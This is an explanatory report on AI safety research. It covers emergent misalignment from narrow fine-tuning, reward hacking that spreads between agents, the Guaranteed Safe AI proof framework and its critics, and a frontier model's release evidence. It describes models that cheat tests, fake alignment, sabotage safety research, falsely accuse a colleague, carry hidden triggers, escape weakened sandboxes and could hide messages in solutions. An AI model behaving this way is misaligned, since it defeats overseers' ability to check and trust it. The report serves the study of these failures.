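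Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company, which has backing from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. An assessor with commercial ties can still find real faults, and OpenAI can check those. Outsiders have more reason to worry about a report of no faults, because they can't tell how thorough the search was.

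## Narrow training that changed a model's behaviour everywhere

Researchers plant unwanted aims in the models used in auditing games. In early 2025, a group of researchers found by accident that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice.

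The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". A developer who had tested only the model's code would have missed it.

### Six thousand insecure programs

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the original experiment and several later ones. In the original, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new programming requests.

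The researchers also asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

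To narrow down the cause, the researchers also trained models on three other datasets:

- the same kind of requests, answered with secure code
- harmful requests that the model learned to obey
- the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching

None of these caused similar misalignment. The last comparison is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the request. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model was probably responding to what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

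In a later experiment, the training data contained no code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue thousands of number sequences, and then removed that instruction from the data. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, but someone screening the dataset for harmful content would have found little to object to. Models fine-tuned on the sequences also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data.

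Format also affected the code models. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including some that had seemed normal on ordinary questions. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Testing a model on unrelated subjects can therefore miss the problem.

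Stopping the training early did not solve the problem either. In the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, misalignment kept rising as the model got better at the coding task, and the researchers found no convenient stopping point at which it had learned the task without becoming misaligned.

Few people seem to have expected this. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later study of the effect, reports that experts surveyed before the original result was published found it highly unexpected. Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, told 80,000 Hours that the survey was small, and that he knew of no earlier theory or argument that predicted this kind of generalisation.

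### Villains in the training data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank (OpenAI, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, 2025).

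To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the auditing tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They compared GPT-4o's activity on 44 questions before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most. They then strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned ones.

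Ten features had the strongest effects. The strongest of these could make the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

One suggested explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villainous ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the imitation of villainous characters. Such characters would also recommend crimes and want to control people, so the model's behaviour changes on those subjects too.

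The model may instead have copied subtle signs of malice from the training answers, which another AI had written. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, where the model learned only from its own answers and a score that favoured bad ones, and misalignment still appeared. Because a score carries little information, this suggests that the model already had some representation of a misaligned character. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in some of the models' chains of thought.

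Later studies support this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI reported in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* that training on bad advice also weakens features associated with a helpful assistant. Restoring the most important of these features brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every model tested.

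### An early warning and an easy repair

The toxic persona feature could be useful as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The tests detected misalignment only when bad examples made up at least 25 per cent of the health data, or 75 per cent of the code data. But the feature was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

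The misalignment was also easy to reverse. It almost disappeared after the researchers trained a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code. Training the model instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced its misalignment rate to 0.5 per cent, even though it had originally become misaligned from insecure code.

This was a fairly easy case, as the researchers acknowledge. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, the misbehaviour was common, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also ranked features by how much their activity changed on the training data alone, without the questions that revealed misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100. But an auditor who didn't know about the misbehaviour would have to work out which of those 100 features mattered, and Wang and colleagues don't know how well that would work.

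Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares the persona account with two others, one emphasising the intentions implied by the data and the other the properties of the training process. The accounts make different predictions, but researchers have tested them on different models and data, so it is hard to tell which is right. They could also be partly compatible. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model learns broad misalignment more easily than misalignment on one task, which would help to explain why training strengthens a whole character.

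### Cheating in training

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating. For example, a coding model may learn to make the tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat in this way affects a model's other behaviour.

Researchers gave models information about possible cheats, either in prompts or in invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

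Anthropic was able to prevent most of this with "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats but doesn't become broadly misaligned. As with the insecure code that users had asked for, training on bad behaviour does much less damage if the context makes the behaviour legitimate.

Others have had mixed results in reproducing the study. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports training four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, but they became broadly misaligned in only some runs.

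Even the highest reported average, 14.8 per cent across six tests, came mostly from one scenario, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain a larger role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules. The model did this 71 per cent of the time, but it gave misaligned answers to only 4.4 per cent of the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. The average over the five tests other than the trading scenario was about 3.6 per cent, so calling the misalignment "broad" somewhat overstates how widely it appeared.

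Jose and Stastny got a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and misalignment rose as it learned to cheat. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting prevented the effect.

They then tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to expose flaws in tests. This seemed to work, as the model approved of cheating when questioned, defended its view in debates and gave its own cheating higher marks. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On an index averaging ten measures, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

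Training on documents did work as intended when Jose and Stastny used it to link cheating with particular ethical views. Models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. The researchers think it is easier to create a new association than to override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. Either way, the model's answers before the final training poorly predicted the effects of that training.

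### How large and how stable is the effect?

The reported rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Many studies still use the original eight questions or a similarly small set, and Domingues and colleagues point out that changing the questions, the AI judge or the score thresholds can change the result. Fine-tuning can also just make a model worse at answering, and a judge may misclassify the poor answers as signs of bad intentions.

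*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences made 5.9 per cent of a model's coherent answers misaligned. That is similar to some published rates for open models fine-tuned on insecure code. But the judge found only 918 of the 1,200 answers coherent, so the training had apparently damaged the model in other ways too. Some of the 54 misaligned answers may be due to that damage.

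*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately and protect them from becoming misaligned again, but that much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers had made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. The paper doesn't test GPT-4o's 120-example repair directly, but it is a reason not to assume that such repairs last.

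Domingues and colleagues developed a more careful test with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions about the topic a model was fine-tuned on, and compared most of the misaligned models with others trained on good answers to the same prompts. These comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the questions weren't causing it. Across eight open models and thirteen datasets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

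The effect is therefore real, but a developer can predict little about what a model will do from a single rate. A low rate can also be misleading. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some attempted fixes only hide the misalignment, which returns when the prompt resembles the original training data.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Betley and colleagues used the word "emergent" partly because the effect was stronger in more capable models. Researchers had already used the word for abilities that seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, and Jason Wei and colleagues described many examples in 2022.

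Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers measure success. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
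|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The accuracy per token rises steadily, but the score for whole answers shoots up.

The same reasoning applies to the jump in three-digit addition that Berti and colleagues describe, where accuracy rises from 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters to 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Measured this way, accuracy rises without a sudden jump, by roughly 19 percentage points per doubling in size at first and 13 points later.

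This weakens the claim that something abrupt happens inside the model, but the jump still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user cares whether the whole answer is correct.

The jump is also still hard to forecast. If a developer predicts a per-token accuracy of 95 per cent, give or take 4 percentage points, the accuracy on ten-token answers could be anywhere from 39 to 90 per cent. The developer must also know in advance which ability to measure.

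As of 2026, developers can estimate a larger model's average loss on text quite well from smaller models, but a given loss doesn't determine which tasks the model can do. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 did no better overall than assuming no change. Betley and colleagues say alignment research still lacks a mature science that could predict when training will cause misalignment.

### Cheating that spread between agents

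Seeing what other models have done can also change a model's behaviour, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code to return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

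When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Further tests traced most of this increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

After agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats for two others:

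| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

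Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and some wrote this in their reasoning, but they can also learn how to pass the test from a cheat that was rejected.

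Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Their cheating rate was 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

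Warnings worked best when they came early. In one experiment with unlabelled work, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid concludes that developers should test agents that can see other agents' graded work. But testers can find much of the weakness without a team. The sentence about acceptance alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. A tester could also give one agent a fake record containing an accepted cheat. The willingness to copy is not emergent by the strict definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, because a single agent shows it. How far cheating spreads is a property of the group, and depends on who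 sees whose work and whether anyone sends a warning.

These experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They are strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't show how often it starts or spreads in ordinary use.

### What it would take to rule out an emergent behaviour

To rule out an emergent behaviour, a developer would need to describe it in advance, show that it can't occur on any input or in any setting, and repeat this whenever the system changes. Since nobody can test every input to a language model, the developer would also need a theory of how training generalises, or some other way to draw conclusions about untested inputs.

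Describing the behaviour is the easiest part. A developer could have written a rule against recommending violence in answers to harmless questions without foreseeing that training on insecure code would cause misalignment. That rule would have covered many of the answers that surprised Betley and colleagues. Developers already have descriptions like this, including the eight kinds of behaviour that Domingues and colleagues measure. But these cover only the harms that somebody has thought of, and broader wording makes the result depend more on a judge's interpretation.

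Verification can cover all the relevant inputs for small networks, such as those of ACAS Xu, and for narrow claims about larger ones. But neither BEAVER's bounds nor sampling would rule out misalignment that appears only with an unknown trigger word. The developer would also have to cover the settings in which the model works, including what it can read from other agents.

A theory of generalisation could partly make up for what tests don't cover. If researchers knew exactly how fine-tuning on code affects a model's answers about politics, they could test its code and draw conclusions about its political answers. The persona account is a start, since it identifies a likely cause and sometimes provides a warning before tests detect misalignment. But it sets no upper limit on how often a model will misbehave. Developers also can't yet use it to predict which training runs will cause broad misalignment,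 as the inconsistent results of Golechha and colleagues illustrate.

Engineers can verify a network again after each change if the checks take little time and computing power, so they could repeat the ACAS Xu proofs after every retraining. Developers can also rerun a language model's tests, but they have no proof of its general behaviour to repeat. Even small changes may matter, since training on 120 examples was enough to greatly change the test results of a misaligned GPT-4o.

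Rechecking a model only when its parameters change is also not enough. Vaid's agents had fixed parameters, yet adding one sentence to their instructions made many of them cheat. A guarantee for such a team would have to cover every record its members might produce, or someone would have to renew it each time an agent submitted work.

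## A proposal to prove whole AI systems safe

Nobody can yet rule out unwanted behaviour in a large network, so some researchers would leave the network unexplained and prove properties of the system around it. The network could compute anything, but any action it proposed would need a proof of safety before the system carried it out.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that proof is the only path to controlling AI systems more capable than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of such approaches. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

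### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose an AI heats a water tank that is at 40 degrees and must stay below 50. In the world model, the temperature changes each hour by the amount of heating the AI chooses, plus between −2 and +3 degrees from weather and water use. If the AI proposes 6 degrees of heating, the worst case is 40 + 6 + 3 = 49, and the verifier approves. If the AI proposes 8, the worst case is 51, so the verifier rejects the proposal and a simple backup controller cools the tank by 5 degrees instead.

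An hour of backup cooling leaves the tank below 48 degrees, even if it starts just under 50. A verifier that checks only one hour ahead can therefore keep the tank below 50 for as long as the system runs, whatever the AI proposes. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic about the tank and doesn't use the AI's parameters.

In general, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm, to each combination of AI and world model. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help set that range.

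Work on the ACAS Xu networks shows why a world model matters. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks' advice, but Bak and Tran found collisions by adding a model of how the aircraft move.

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a more radical plan, in which AI would discover useful algorithms and other AI tools would turn them into ordinary code that carries a proof of its compliance. Hardware would run only code with such a proof. They expected that most powerful deployed systems would then not be neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's trouble with a 432-parameter model suggests that extracting such code from a large model is a long way off. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the network to stay as it is, and argue that its surroundings may be easier to describe than the network. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

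### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale:

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
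| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked, and at level 9 it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

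A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low one on another. BEAVER's bounds would probably reach level 9 on the verifier scale, but its specification for toxicity was only an automatic classifier.

### A DNA machine that refuses dangerous orders

A DNA synthesis machine builds molecules to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Both sides of the dispute discuss this example, but they have not always meant the same guarantee:

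| Specification | What the world model must cover | What people must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine's software and hardware, and how an attacker could tamper with them | Whether everything on the list is safe |
| Never make certain known pathogens | The same, plus which variants count as the same pathogen | Whether the list of pathogens is complete |
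| Keep the risk of harm from any sequence below a limit | The machine, and how molecules cause disease | The definition of harm, and the limit |

The approved list is the easiest to work with. The property to prove is that the machine makes only sequences on the list, for every order and every state the machine can be in. Engineers would have to show that no message can start synthesis without passing the check, and that nobody can get round the check by tampering with the hardware. The proof involves no biology, because a biosafety board has already chosen the list.

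That guarantee would be useful but narrow. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 DNA letters, so the board could approve only a tiny share, and every new design would have to wait for approval. Users might also join approved fragments into a longer sequence the board never considered.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the most ambitious version, in which an AI verifies for any genetic sequence that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks such a proof is far out of reach. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

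Hatfield-Dodds was criticising the 2023 paper. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe, and had assumed a list of approved sequences. But their paper also said that AI systems for biochemical design should withhold any design that wasn't "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds had read it fairly.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, suggests a conservative test for whether a virus could infect people in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so a verifier could compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus's genetic sequence only if no pair would let it in. The verifier would need to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. The test would wrongly reject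 some gene therapies, which is acceptable if safety matters more.

The shortcut makes the problem much smaller, though Ammann concedes that the wider defence system she would build on it is beyond current capabilities. The shortcut also covers only viruses that infect people. Someone could put the gene for a toxin into a bacterium and do harm without any virus entering a cell, so a bound on all harm would need a separate argument for each such route.

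### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that a prover would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run correctly but no proof that it would land.

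Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. The tank model sets limits on how far the temperature can move, without predicting what it will be. It doesn't need perfect measurements either. If the thermometer could be wrong by one degree, the verifier can assume that the tank is at 41. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people in a similar way, by listing what people might do without predicting which of those things they will do.

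But a model may have to be so loose to be true that it is no longer useful. If the weather and water use could add 15 degrees in an hour, even the backup might let the tank reach 50, and the verifier couldn't approve anything. Hatfield-Dodds expects this to happen in practice. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that such useful bounds are feasible.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the tank model is wrong in one hour out of 10,000. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guaranteed probability of safety drops to 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42 per cent. Many of the errors might be harmless, but the formula treats them all as unsafe.

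Raising the guarantee to 99 per cent would require fewer than about one error per 870,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by observation alone would take about 2.6 million error-free hours, or 300 years. Engineers often have better evidence, such as the maximum power of a heater. Without it, the proof depends on the kind of sampling it was supposed to replace.

Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the running system and switch to a backup if observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but says it would be pointless if one believed the guarantee. That isn't quite right, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But he has a point about the name, since most people would not expect "guaranteed safe" to include such a condition.

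Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is probably the best argument for the framework. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier has to bound the results of every plan it might approve.

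### Moving the difficulty

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Developers no longer have to prove anything about billions of weights, but they must convince others that the world model matches reality. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about why each failure would or wouldn't happen.

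Moving a problem can still make it easier, as the tank example shows. It helps when the surroundings are simpler than the network, which may be true of a power grid or a computer chip, but a chatbot's surroundings include its users' minds. Ammann agrees that the framework suits chatbots poorly, and recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and that have little chaotic behaviour.

This concession leads to another of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints, that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the plan is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when asked why it matters. He knows the proposal well, having attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship.

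Ammann proposes a safeguard against one danger from advanced AI, that a system could hide a message in an approved solution. If a task has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one, so the AI could only give it or decline, and that choice conveys at most one bit. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could meet this condition, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure. The share is probably small, because most useful tasks, such as writing a report, have many good solutions.

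### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model wouldn't define which outcomes are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues propose defining harm by scoring each outcome from 0 to 1 and setting a default score for what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if its outcome scores below the default and a different event would have led to a higher-scoring outcome.

Suppose an AI adviser recommends drug A and the patient ends up with a score of 0.5, when drug B would have led to 0.8. The advice was harmful if the default is 0.7, but not if the patient was very ill and the default is 0.4, even though B was still the better choice. Whether advice counts as harmful therefore depends on who sets the default and the scores. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

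A simpler test used in place of harm can fail when a capable system searches for ways to pass it, because some of those ways may still be harmful. For example, if the charity trained its assistant to pass a check for donors' names, the assistant might learn to give clues instead, such as "the only dentist in the village".

Ammann replies that most applications need only a list of states to avoid, such as a tank at 50 degrees, rather than a full account of human values. Outsiders can also read and criticise an explicit rule, which is much harder with preferences encoded in a network's weights.

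### The argument from adversaries

Tegmark and Omohundro think proof is worth the effort because the opponent may be a highly capable AI, which could manipulate people's beliefs and fabricate evidence but couldn't prove something false. They also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

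This works for a computer with a complete mathematical description, although the proof may be far too long to find. It doesn't work the same way for the physical world, because the axioms may be incomplete. If no proof exists, that shows only that a violation is consistent with the axioms. For example, if the tank model left out the limits on the weather, nobody could prove the tank safe, even though the actual weather would be no hotter.

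The more practical part of the argument is sound, since attackers look for rare failures, which a system can have even when its average failure rate is low. But a proof protects only against the attacks included in its model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

A gatekeeper also controls only the AI systems that people connect to it. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by running its recommendations in a loop. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof, so the plan requires international agreement as well as mathematics.

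### Cheaper proofs in 2026

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited an AI system that could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in MetaMath, a library of proved results. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of major theorems that nobody had proved before.

A simple program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. One MetaMath checker is 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

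Companies have begun to apply these abilities to software. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is involved in &Truth, a new company that plans to prove AI-generated software correct.

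In these cases, much of the specification already existed. A mathematical conjecture is stated precisely, and the original library defined what the faster version should compute. The charity has no such specification for "don't reveal donors".

Ammann expects AI assistants to help by drafting models and rules, and by showing people surprising consequences of what they have written. An assistant might have found the dentist example before the charity's website went live, but the staff would still have had to decide whether it counted as a leak. They would also need to check that the AI hadn't left a convenient gap in the rules. For this reason, Ammann wants narrow AI systems for this job and models that people can audit.

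World models have probably benefited least. A better prover can work out what follows from assumptions about a virus, but someone still has to do experiments to find out whether the assumptions are true. AI may speed up those experiments too.

Ammann's more recent account of the field is consistent with this. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that as proof becomes easier to scale, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her reading list includes a March 2026 paper by S. K. Lahiri, which describes turning people's intentions into formal specifications as "a grand challenge" in its title.

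### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann wrote this as director of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK funding body. Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024 to put the framework into practice. ARIA wanted to build a gatekeeper AI and give AI systems the kind of quantitative safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The planned applications included energy networks and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

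The programme has since changed direction and cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, and that rapid progress had ruled this out. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In her May thesis, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

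The programme now builds open-source tools that help AI agents write verified software, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. An earlier American programme set a good precedent by putting verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into vehicles such as a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers.

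This is a sensible use of proofs that are easy to produce, but it is a much smaller goal than proving a whole AI system safe. A verified firewall could protect a water system from an AI attacking through the network, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about what the AI will do elsewhere.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Some of these projects have closed and others are still active. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising applications. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test them. The interviews show that much of a world model still has to come from people who know the field.

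A better test should come from the £20 million that *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced for teams that use AI to build security components with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and an independent team will attack what they produce. As of mid-November 2026, ARIA had not named the winners of its first call. Applicants to the next round were due to hear on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

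Hatfield-Dodds, who called the agenda "vaporware" in early 2025, said he would love to see a demonstration project. Components that survive these attacks would be good evidence that AI can make verified software practical. He already broadly supports that use of AI, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

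## What was known about a frontier model when it was released

Nobody can prove that a leading language model is safe, but companies release new ones every few weeks, relying on tests, monitoring and judgement. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company also offers the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

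Anthropic released the model with a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Most of the reasoning for that rating comes from a longer risk report that it had published in August. Engineers call this kind of report a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

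### The evidence Anthropic offered

Much of the evidence comes from tests of behaviour. In one, Anthropic weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

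The drop from 39 per cent is a big improvement, but the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is too small to mean much. The model still got out of the sandbox in about one scenario in 32. The sandbox was deliberately weak, so that rate doesn't predict how often the model would get out of a well-built one.

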